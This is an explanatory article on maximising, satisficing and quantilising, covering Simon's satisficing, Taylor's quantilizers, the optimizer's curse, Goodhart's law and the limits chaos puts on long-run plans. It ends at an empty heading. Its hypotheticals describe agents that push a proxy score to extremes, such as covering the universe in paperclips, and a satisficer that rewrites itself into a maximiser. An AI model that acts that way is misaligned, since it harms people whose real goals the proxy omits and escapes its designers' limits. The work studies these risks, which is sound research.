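# Do satisficing and quantilising avoid extreme outcomes from optimising long-run plans?

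## What do maximising, satisficing and quantilising mean?

Maximising, satisficing and quantilising are three rules for choosing one plan out of many. A maximiser takes the plan with the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts a plan whose score reaches a set threshold. A quantiliser draws a plan at random from the best-scoring share of a distribution that its designers trust. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people decide when their knowledge and time are limited. AI safety researchers later took it up because they worried that a powerful planner that always takes the top-scoring plan will tend to choose an extreme one, which either has drastic effects or scores highly by mistake. One of these researchers, Jessica Taylor, proposed quantilising in 2015 for the same reason.

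A plan here is a full sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, over the whole period considered. To compare plans, an agent needs a world model, which predicts what would follow from each plan, and a proxy score, which turns the predicted outcome into a number for ranking the plans. Where the model allows several outcomes, the agent ranks plans by expected score, the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. The score is called a proxy because it stands in for what the designers care about and may differ from it. Taylor's abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) printed in its 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that a plan does but its proxy score leaves out.

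*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the simplest form of maximising as a procedure that takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Which action it returns depends on the function and on how many actions the procedure compares.

### Satisficing as an answer to limits on search

Economic theory in the 1950s mostly assumed that people and firms maximise. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, lists what maximising requires. People and firms must know every alternative, know or be able to compute its consequences, be certain how they will value those consequences, and have one consistent measure for comparing results of very different kinds. Simon's doubts went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where two public bodies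 ran the city's playgrounds together and kept disagreeing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two, but they couldn't because nobody had a way to measure those returns.

The lecture names two papers, from 1955 and 1956, as first steps towards a formal alternative. *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (McSweeney, 2010), which accompanies a reprint of the 1955 paper, traces that paper to a study Simon wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1953. One of the 1955 paper's examples is the sale of a house. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and that anything above it is satisfactory. An obvious objection is that a rational owner should prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's simplest reply is that offers may arrive one after another, so the owner has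 to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

An appendix to the paper calculates the owner's best acceptance price for any given day. It equals what he can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day and he sets his price optimally from then on. To compute it, he needs practically the whole probability distribution of future offers. An owner without that knowledge can start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust the price up or down until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

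Simon's second example is chess, where the player looks for a good move instead of the best one. When alternatives come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one. The 1955 paper includes this rule but uses only the word "satisfactory". The verb "satisfice" appears in the 1956 paper, on organisms that must meet several needs in an uncertain environment. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later account of that work, in which even natural selection counts as satisficing, because survivors only have to be fitter than their competitors.

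Simon's chooser uses a threshold because his ability to search is limited. He stops looking because going further takes time and calculation, and because he cannot tell what he would find. Nothing is wrong with the better option he missed, and he would have been right to take it if someone had offered it to him without any further search.

### Satisficing as a safety measure

Writers on AI safety kept the threshold but gave a different reason for it. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* starts from the premise that nobody can specify human welfare well enough to be sure that an agent's objective matches it almost perfectly. It concludes that powerful agents should not optimise any objective. On this view, the top-scoring plan is suspect even if finding it takes no effort, which is close to the reverse of Simon's position.

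In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) describes a satisficer whose score is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected score of 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten paperclips, it has reached its target and can stop. A maximiser would keep building. If its score stopped rising at ten, it would count the paperclips again and again to become slightly surer that it had ten. Armstrong describes the satisficer's appeal in order to dispute it. He argues that an agent able to rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

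The same hope appears in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Its example task is to paint one car pink. A maximiser has reason to go to absurd lengths, because it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. An agent that accepts any plan with a chance of at least 0.95 can paint the car and stop. But it may also accept the absurd plan, since that plan meets the 0.95 threshold too.

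That last point matters much less for Simon's description of chess players than for safety. He conceded that when a player has several winning moves, his theory could not predict which one the player would choose, because it did not predict the order in which the player would examine them. Whether a threshold keeps a planner away from dangerous plans depends mostly on which of the acceptable plans the planner takes.

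Simon also held that the threshold, which he called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In the lecture he added that in the long run such a chooser might do as well as an optimal one, once search costs are counted. A moving threshold suits a theory of business decisions, but it would be a defect in a planner that finds good plans easily, because the threshold would keep rising and the planner would come to resemble a maximiser. The targets in Armstrong's and Arbital's examples are therefore fixed in advance. Others use a range instead of a minimum. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, gives the example of keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, and presents this as a different approach from satisficing.

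### Quantilising

Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, describes a rule for quantilising. The rule starts with a base distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over plans. It might, for example, give each plan the probability that a person would carry it out. The agent ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top share q, say the best 1 per cent, and draws one of these at random in proportion to their weights in the base distribution.

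MIRI describes quantilising as a formalisation of satisficing, and both allow plans that fall short of the best. But a quantiliser's threshold depends on what the base distribution would produce anyway, so nobody has to decide beforehand which score is good enough. Quantilising also specifies how the agent picks among the plans above the threshold, which Simon left to the order of search.

The share q is a share of probability. A plan that hardly anyone would ever carry out has almost no weight in a base distribution built from human behaviour, and a high score does not increase that weight. The top 1 per cent therefore consists mostly of unusually successful versions of things that people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later technical post, similarly describes the base distribution as marking out the domain in which the proxy score is well-behaved, and says that aggressive optimisation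 is likely to land outside that domain. With q at 100 per cent the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it moves towards maximising. Taylor's theorems, which relate the expected hidden cost of a quantiliser to that of its base distribution, depend on the size of q.

### A planner with 50 decisions

A planner that makes 50 decisions, with ten options at each, has 10^50 possible plans, counting every fixed sequence of choices. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 3 × 10^33 years to score them all, so Simon's limit on search applies here too. A real planner scores only some of the plans, or uses shortcuts to find the high-scoring ones.

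Plans drawn from the base distribution have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a plan that scores 2 is two standard deviations better than average. The mean and standard deviation alone don't determine how common very high scores are. For a first comparison, suppose the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve and the base distribution gives all 10^50 plans the same probability.

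| Rule | Plans it may end with | How it picks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | The single highest-scoring plan | No choice remains, barring ties |
| Satisficer, threshold 2 | About 2.3 per cent of all plans, or 2.3 × 10^48 | The threshold alone leaves this open |
| Quantiliser, q = 1 per cent | The 10^48 plans that score about 2.33 or more | At random, with equal chances |

Equal probabilities keep the arithmetic simple but are unrealistic. If the base distribution reflects what people would do, a few familiar plans might have half the probability, and nearly all of the 10^50 would have almost none. The top 1 per cent would still be 1 per cent of the probability, but it could contain a tiny fraction of the plans.

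### Three ways in which a chosen plan can be extreme

Suppose the planner picks a plan with a score of 6. Under the normal curve, a score that high turns up about once in a billion draws, and plans can reach it in more than one way. MIRI's example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer illustrates this if the score measures how far cancer rates fall.

A plan may score highly because its outcome really is extreme. For example, the planner may have found a cure that makes cancer rates collapse as predicted, so the plan is worth the 6 it scored. Such outcomes can be welcome, but they can also be alarming, as when an agent covers the universe in paperclips because its score counts paperclips. A rule that avoids unusual plans gives up some of the cures along with the catastrophes. MIRI acknowledges this, writing that agents which avoid extraordinary strategies reduce both the benefits and the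 risks of very capable AI.

Alternatively, the score may misvalue the outcome. MIRI's example is a plan that lowers cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. Even if the world model predicts every detail correctly, including the extra deaths, the plan will still score 6 because the score counts only cancer. If the deaths should subtract 10 on the same scale, the plan's true value is minus 4. Misvalued outcomes are often truly extreme too. The paperclip universe is extreme, and its score is also wrong for anyone who wanted the universe for other things.

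The remaining possibility is that the world model mispredicts the outcome. For example, the planner expects a new drug to work, but the drug does nothing. The score would have been correct for the predicted outcome, but the plan is actually worth 0 or less. Some error of this kind is hard to avoid because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world and so cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Simon had made a related observation that practitioners of management science find either the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. A maximiser with a world model finds the optimum for a simplified world, so how good its plan is in the real world depends on what the model leaves out. In a plan of 50 decisions, there is plenty of time for those omissions to affect the outcome.

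These failures need different remedies. With a perfect world model, useless drugs would no longer score 6, but the plan that trades cancer for another illness would be easier to find. A perfect scoring rule would exclude that plan, but useless drugs would still score 6.

The choice rules also address only some of these failures. A satisficer with a threshold of 2 doesn't need to look for a plan that scores 6, which helps with outcomes that are extreme because the score rewards extremity. Satisficing helps much less with the other failures, since a plan with a large hidden harm can score 2, and so can a plan that the world model overrates. A quantiliser gives some protection against both kinds of flawed plan if they are rare in the base distribution. If people make such plans often, ranking can increase the risk by moving the overrated ones into the top share, from which the agent draws.

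## Why does searching more plans produce a more extreme choice?

A score of 6 is rare under the normal curve, but a maximiser that scores a billion plans should expect its best plan to score about 6. The planner can reach a more extreme score just by looking at more plans of the same kind and keeping the best. When the plans are random draws, researchers call this best-of-N sampling.

### How fast the best score grows

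Suppose that N plans have independent scores, and let T(x) be the chance that a given plan scores above x. On average, N × T(x) plans score above x, so the best score should lie near the x at which N × T(x) equals 1. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives the exact version for large N. If x rises with N so that N × T(x) approaches a number τ, the chance that no plan scores above x approaches e^(−τ). When τ = 1, the best plan scores above x about 63 per cent of the time.

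For normal scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, T(x) shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting N × e^(−x²/2) equal to 1 and solving for x gives √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best score therefore grows so slowly that squaring the number of plans raises it by only about 40 per cent.

The formula overestimates the average best score in small searches. For a million plans, it gives 5.26, but DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated 4.86. They recommend dropping the formula unless N is "fantastically large", and suggest instead using the score that one plan in about 1.78 × N exceeds. For 10^50 plans, the choice of method hardly matters, since the formula gives 15.2 and their more detailed expansion gives 15.0.

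The best score grows much faster with the number of plans when the distribution has a heavy tail. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where T(x) = 1/x^α for x above 1, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Among N plans, the expected number scoring above x is N/x^α, which equals 1 when x = N^(1/α), so the best score is roughly N^(1/α). With α = 3, searching a thousand times as many plans multiplies this score by ten. The table compares the two distributions, with scores in standard deviations above the mean.

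| Plans searched | Average best score, normal | Average best score, Pareto with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 10^4 | 3.85 | 32 |
| 10^6 | 4.86 | 155 |
| 10^9 | 6.09 | 1,560 |
| 10^50 | 15.0 | 7 × 10^16 |

With only three plans, the best score is lower under the heavy-tailed distribution than under the normal one, so a small sample is a poor guide to what a large search will find. The best plan also leads the rest by more when scores are heavy-tailed. Among a million normal scores, the best beats the runner-up by about 0.2 on average. Among Pareto scores with α = 3, it beats the runner-up by more than 26 per cent half the time.

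Real scores have upper limits, so none reaches 7 × 10^16 standard deviations. A chance of success, for example, cannot exceed 1. As N grows, the best score approaches the limit, and further search improves it less and less. The planner still chooses the plan that scores closest to the limit, like the maximiser that goes to absurd lengths to be surer that a car is pink.

How extreme the outcome is also depends on how large a standard deviation is in real terms. If small differences between plans lead to very different outcomes, as they do under chaotic dynamics, even an outcome a few standard deviations from the mean can be drastic.

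### When plans resemble each other

Real plans don't have independent scores. Two plans that agree on 49 of their 50 decisions will usually turn out much alike, so scoring the second adds little to the search. This correlation lowers the figures in the table, and no correlation can push normal scores far above them. Nobel's notes give √(2 ln N) as an upper limit on the average best score, whether or not the scores are independent. For any positive number s, e^(s × best score) is at most the sum of e^(s × score) over all the plans, and for normal scores that sum averages N × e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average best score is at most (ln N)/s + s/2, which is smallest when s = √(2 ln N) and then equals √(2 ln N).

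Correlation between plans' scores can matter a lot for the planner with 50 decisions. Suppose each option adds a fixed amount to the plan's score, whatever the planner decides elsewhere. If those amounts are independent normal draws, scaled so that the scores of the 10^50 plans still have a standard deviation of 1, the best plan scores about 11.5 instead of 15. But the planner can now find that plan easily by taking the best of the ten options at each decision, which means looking at 500 options instead of 10^50 plans. The number of plans that a computer scores one by one can therefore badly understate how hard it is searching.

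The best score also has a lower limit, though a weaker one. Hartigan (2014), in *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables*, proved that for large N the best of N correlated normal scores is at least about √(2 ln N) times the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is 1 for independent scores, but 0 when some scores follow exactly from others, as they do in the planner with fixed amounts. The theorem's lower limit for that planner is therefore 0, even though the best plan scores 11.5.

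### The optimizer's curse

Growth in the best score matters more when the scores contain errors, because a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan favours plans whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and studied it in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

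In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly 0. The analyst's estimates are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, the figure for three plans in the table above, so someone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

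The general result requires only that the estimates be unbiased. If plan A has the highest estimate and plan B is truly the best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and don't affect which plan is truly best. A's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can lead the analyst to choose the wrong plan.

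Smith and Winkler also varied the true values, spacing the three alternatives a distance Δ apart. An error in their simulation model made the disappointments they published too small, as they reported in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

| Distance Δ | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
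| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment still shrinks as the alternatives move apart, but much more slowly than the original paper suggested. When they are 2 apart, the analyst picks the right one 92 per cent of the time but overestimates it by 0.21 on average.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman takes the view that the curse damages only forecasts, not decisions. He describes a decision tree in which someone first learns which of several situations they are in and then chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Choosing the option with the higher estimate is sensible in each situation. The mistake is averaging those winning estimates to value the whole tree, because each of them is too high on average. Gelman compares this with the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated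 the cost. He studied the tree problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper, written independently of Smith and Winkler's.

Overestimates add up over a long plan, whereas averaging over a tree keeps the overestimate without enlarging it. Suppose that in the planner with 50 decisions, all ten options at each decision are equally good, and the amounts they seem to add are pure error. The planner overrates each option it takes by only about 0.23, but over 50 decisions the total is the full 11.5.

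### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states a prior, a probability distribution for the plans' true values. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance σ², the corrected estimate is the original multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when σ² is larger.

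If the planner corrects its estimates using the right prior and error distribution, the optimiser's curse disappears. Each corrected estimate is the plan's expected true value given the original estimates, so it accounts for the chance that a high estimate was luck. This holds however many plans the planner compares and however it uses the estimates to choose.

When all the errors are the same size and the plans share one normal prior, shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean doesn't change their ranking. A maximiser picks the same plan but expects less from it, which fits Gelman's description. When the errors differ in size, shrinking can reverse the ranking. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan has an estimate of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, while an unfamiliar plan has an estimate of 4 and an error with a standard deviation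 of 2. The corrected estimates are 2.4 and 0.8. A planner that ranks by the raw estimates picks the unfamiliar plan and loses 1.6 in expected value. Here the curse leads to a bad decision by biasing the planner toward the plans it understands least.

The correction depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one, and that a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias in place. The remaining bias grows with the number of plans searched. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the right correction is to halve every estimate. The best of a million estimates is about 6.9, and that plan is worth about 3.4. An analyst who assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2 will multiply by 0.8 and expect 5.5, which is 2.1 too much. With the same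 wrong prior, the overestimate is only 0.36 for three plans and 6.4 for 10^50 independent plans.

A wrong prior can also leave the unfamiliar plan ranked first after the correction. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 4 for the true values, the corrected estimate is about 2.95 for the familiar plan and 3.2 for the unfamiliar one.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes Bayesian analysis as sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably especially under selection. It proposes giving each experiment its own additional shrinkage factor, which makes the correction more robust when the shared prior is wrong. Someone still has to decide how large errors can plausibly be. For a very large search, that decision mostly concerns the tail of the error distribution, where there are few observations to check it against.

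### When harder selection stops helping

The effect of the tail is easiest to see if every score is a sum:

score = true value + error

A hidden cost counts as error here, so the cancer plan that scores 6 but is worth minus 4 has an error of 10.

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and both follow the normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, a plan's true value is then half its score, so a plan that scores 4 is worth about 2 and one that scores 8 is worth about 4. Selecting for higher scores therefore keeps producing better plans on average, although half of each gain in score is error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this gap between score and true value regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In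 this variant, selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

How much the planner loses depends on the tail of the error distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about this for errors that are independent of true value. They considered all plans that score above a threshold, as if a satisficer were choosing among them at random, and studied how the average true value of those plans changes as the threshold rises.

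- If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as the normal curve does, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently thinner, the average true value falls back to the average of all plans. The planner then gains nothing from selection.

The difference depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under the normal curve, fewer than 1 per cent of the errors above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high score most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. With a Pareto tail and α = 3, about 97 per cent of the errors above 100 are also above 101. Since a slightly larger error is almost as likely, a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error attached to an ordinary plan.

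The table shows this for normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of 1. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.87, and the Pareto errors have α = 3.

| Plans kept, by score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1 per cent | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

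The two are indistinguishable at the top 10 per cent. With Pareto errors, a planner that searches a million plans and keeps the highest-scoring one does far worse than a planner that draws at random from the top tenth. The highest-scoring plan has a score of around 100 but is worth practically the same as a plan picked without regard to score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by measuring the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates. With normal errors, this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the errors are a tenth as large as the variation in true value, the score remains useful until the planner keeps only roughly 2 × 10^−22 of the candidates. With exponential errors and a bounded goal, the correlation reaches zero at a certain point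 and the average true value levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, such as Pareto errors, the correlation turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas show that selection can't do worse than a random choice as long as the error is independent of true value. For any given size of error, a minimum score sets a minimum true value, which can't lower the average. This holds for every size of error, so it holds overall. The harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong version is that the planner loses the gains that milder selection would have brought.

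They also offer a rough guide to how selective a planner can safely be when errors may follow a power law. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, the planner should keep about the top half of plans. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is very cautious for some distributions. In the table above, the correlation is only about 0.76, yet true value keeps improving until the planner is keeping only about the top tenth. Their derivation assumes small errors and a true value with an upper limit, so the numbers don't apply to every planner.

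El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates approaches 1. A search for cancer cures might be like this if a few treatments are enormously better than the rest and trials measure them fairly well. An extreme score would then be good evidence of an extremely good plan, and a rule that avoids extremes would give up a lot of value.

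Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence on which kind of tail occurs in practice. They examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. In one test, the scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal, which is a light-tailed distribution. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, and if they are also independent of true quality, selecting hard for high scores should be safe. But Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with small reward models, true quality fell as optimisation continued. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true quality.

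### Errors that depend on the plan

The least plausible assumption in these results is independence, which means that a reckless plan is no more likely to be overrated than a careful one. If that assumption is false, even light-tailed errors can make selection useless.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plans' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plans worth between -1 and 1 are scored with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every true value, but they spread more widely than the true values, so a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of high-scoring plans approaches 0 as the score rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because plans worth close to 1 need the smallest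 errors to reach a high score. Either way, selecting for higher scores eventually stops helping, even though the errors are unbiased and have light tails.

The outcome can also be worse than a random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, examined normally distributed values and errors that depend on each other. In the long run, each extra point of score changes the average true value by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. They prove that a higher score still means a higher average true value if a is larger than b, because c can then never be negative enough to outweigh a. If b is larger than a, c can outweigh a. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the planner tends to overrate worse plans by more, and each extra point of score lowers the average true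 value by a quarter of a point.

For heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where true value can't fall below 0 and averages 1 before selection. Plans with low true values tend to have large errors, so the average true value of the selected plans falls to 0 as the threshold rises. It falls faster here when the Pareto tail is lighter, so how error relates to value can matter as much as how heavy the tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a worse case, where the true value of the selected plans falls without limit. The errors in that case average zero and have the same variance for every true value, but their tails are heaviest for the worst plans.

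El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The designers' measure of user satisfaction underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure got 61,099, but its true satisfaction was 986, while the best available version's was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, because the simulation is very simple. But it shows how an algorithm that changes its surroundings can produce rare, very large errors among candidates that the measure otherwise ranks fairly well.

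Manheim and Garrabrant call failures at the far end of a scale extremal Goodhart. Worlds with extreme scores may differ from the ordinary worlds in which people observed that the score and the goal went together. One cause is a model that is too simple. It can fit ordinary cases well because the terms it leaves out are small there, then fail where those terms become large. Learned world models are vulnerable to this because their training data come mostly from ordinary cases. The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relationship between score and goal changes beyond some boundary. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

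Scores may become unreliable only above a level that small searches rarely reach. Suppose that scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and that scores up to 5 are exactly right but any plan scoring above 5 is worth 10 less than its score. A maximiser that searches 10,000 plans has a 0.3 per cent chance of choosing one of these overrated plans. The chance rises to about 25 per cent with a million plans, and with a billion it is practically certain. Engineers who tested the planner on 10,000 plans at a time would almost always find that the chosen plan's score was right, and a Bayesian correction fitted to those results would have no errors to correct.

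## What does chaos do to the value of a long-run plan?

Some errors in a plan's score would remain even if the planner had a perfect theory of the world. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so even a planner that knows every law of motion cannot predict its plan's effects beyond a certain time. How this affects the choice of plan depends on how much of the chaos the planner can predict and whether it can react as events unfold.

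### The prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a system start a small distance apart. In a chaotic system, the distance after a time t is about e^(λt) times the original distance. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby paths separate. To find out how long a forecast stays useful, set the grown error equal to the largest error the planner can tolerate and solve for t:

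horizon = ln(tolerated error / initial error) / λ

Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement extends it only a little. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds 2.3/λ, however precise the instruments already were.

According to ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos* (2012), part of a graduate textbook, a system is chaotic only if errors grow and paths mix. The paths stay within a limited region, so those that separate eventually fold back and pass close to each other again. The error therefore stops growing once it is as large as the region. By then the planner may still know which region the system is in, but it has practically no idea where in that region.

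Chaotic systems differ greatly in how far ahead they can be predicted. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson estimate that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second, whereas chaos in the Earth's mantle probably takes more than 100,000 years to matter. The solar system is also chaotic, yet astronomers easily predict where the planets will be next year. Chaos limits a plan only if the plan depends on the details of a system further ahead than those details can be predicted.

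### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) works out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are L = 5 cm wide. Heninger follows two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards the same disk.

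1. The balls hit the curved surface at slightly different points. Seen from the disk's centre, these points are at least d/R apart in angle.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the directions of the two balls now differ by at least 2d/R.
3. The balls travel at least L before they reach another disk, by which time they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's measurements, that is 5d.

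The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, which makes λ at least ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. If the initial error is the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, and the player can tolerate an error of one disk radius, 2 cm, the horizon is at most ln(0.02/10^−10)/1.61, or 11.9 bounces. After 12 bounces the error is at least 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk might miss it. Better equipment can't extend the horizon much, because under quantum mechanics the ball's velocity becomes less certain as its position becomes more certain.

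To fix 50 bounces in advance, a player would have to place the ball to within about 2 × 10^−37 metres, which is more than 10^26 times smaller than an atom.

### How a small change in a plan changes its score

Changing an early action slightly has the same effect as moving the starting point slightly. Two nearly identical plans can therefore have very different outcomes.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies this for policies, which are rules that choose an action from the current state. A policy's score is the sum of the results of all future steps, where each step has γ times the weight of the one before and γ is slightly below 1. With each step, the gap between two nearby runs grows by a factor of e^λ and the weight is multiplied by γ. If λ is less than −ln γ, the weights shrink faster than the gap grows, so a small change to the policy has a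 proportionally small effect on the score. If λ is greater than −ln γ, a change of size δ can alter the score by an amount proportional to δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. The closer α is to 0, the less this effect shrinks as δ shrinks.

In the pinball game with γ = 0.99, α is only 0.006. Moving the ball by an atom's width leaves roughly the first 12 bounces much the same but can change all the later ones, which make up 89 per cent (0.99^12) of the total weight.

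Wang and colleagues also measured the effect in simulations. For a single pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the score changed smoothly with the policy. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum with a motor at its middle joint, they estimated α at 0.43 when γ was 0.9. At that value, a change a hundred times smaller has an effect only about seven times smaller. When they raised γ to 0.99, a common setting, the score became completely jagged. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single training update can therefore change the total reward substantially.

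The theorem sets an upper limit on how jagged the score can be, and in some systems the score is smoother than that. For example, a score that ignores the chaotic part of the system stays smooth. A score over a fixed number of steps is also smooth in the strict mathematical sense if the dynamics are smooth. But this smoothness is of little practical use when errors grow fivefold per step, because a score that depends on step 50 can then be up to 5^50 times as sensitive to the first action as to the last.

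### Chaos that the planner cannot predict

Whether a search can exploit this sensitivity depends on what the planner knows. A player who can aim only to the nearest millimetre can't choose between launches an atom's width apart. An aim's expected score is the average over all the launches that might result from it. Beyond the horizon, the launches from nearly every aim have spread over all the available paths. The later bounces therefore add about the same amount to nearly every aim's expected score, so the search can't use them to choose between plans.

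Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe the same averaging mathematically. They treat the score as a sum of waves of different widths and show that random noise in the actions smooths it in the same way that heat spreading through a metal bar evens out the bar's temperature. Noise with a standard deviation of σ multiplies the height of a wave of frequency k by e^(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a broad wave with k = 1 keeps 99.5 per cent of its height, while a narrow one with k = 50 keeps less than a hundred-thousandth.

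Averaging over noise can also remove a good plan. In a simulated task with a flying quadrotor, Wang and colleagues found that the best policy sat on a narrow spike in value, which the noise erased. This was a loss because they added the noise for training, and the finished policy could have run without it. If the noise comes from the world, nobody can carry out such a plan accurately enough to benefit, so the planner is right to ignore it.

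The averaging protects a planner only if the planner actually does it. Suppose every plan has an expected score of 0 and chance moves the outcome by one standard deviation. A planner that simulates each of a billion plans once and keeps the best will estimate that plan's score at about 6, purely because of luck. Averaging 100 simulations per plan cuts the error to a tenth, but the best plan still appears to score about 0.6. This is the optimiser's curse again, and it also arises when a learned world model wrongly represents chaotic outcomes as predictable.

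An honest planner can still choose between plans by the statistics of their outcomes. For example, it can predict that a drained marsh will be drier on average, even though nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson say that for fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable even when individual events aren't. In harder cases, the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

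### Chaos that the planner can partly predict

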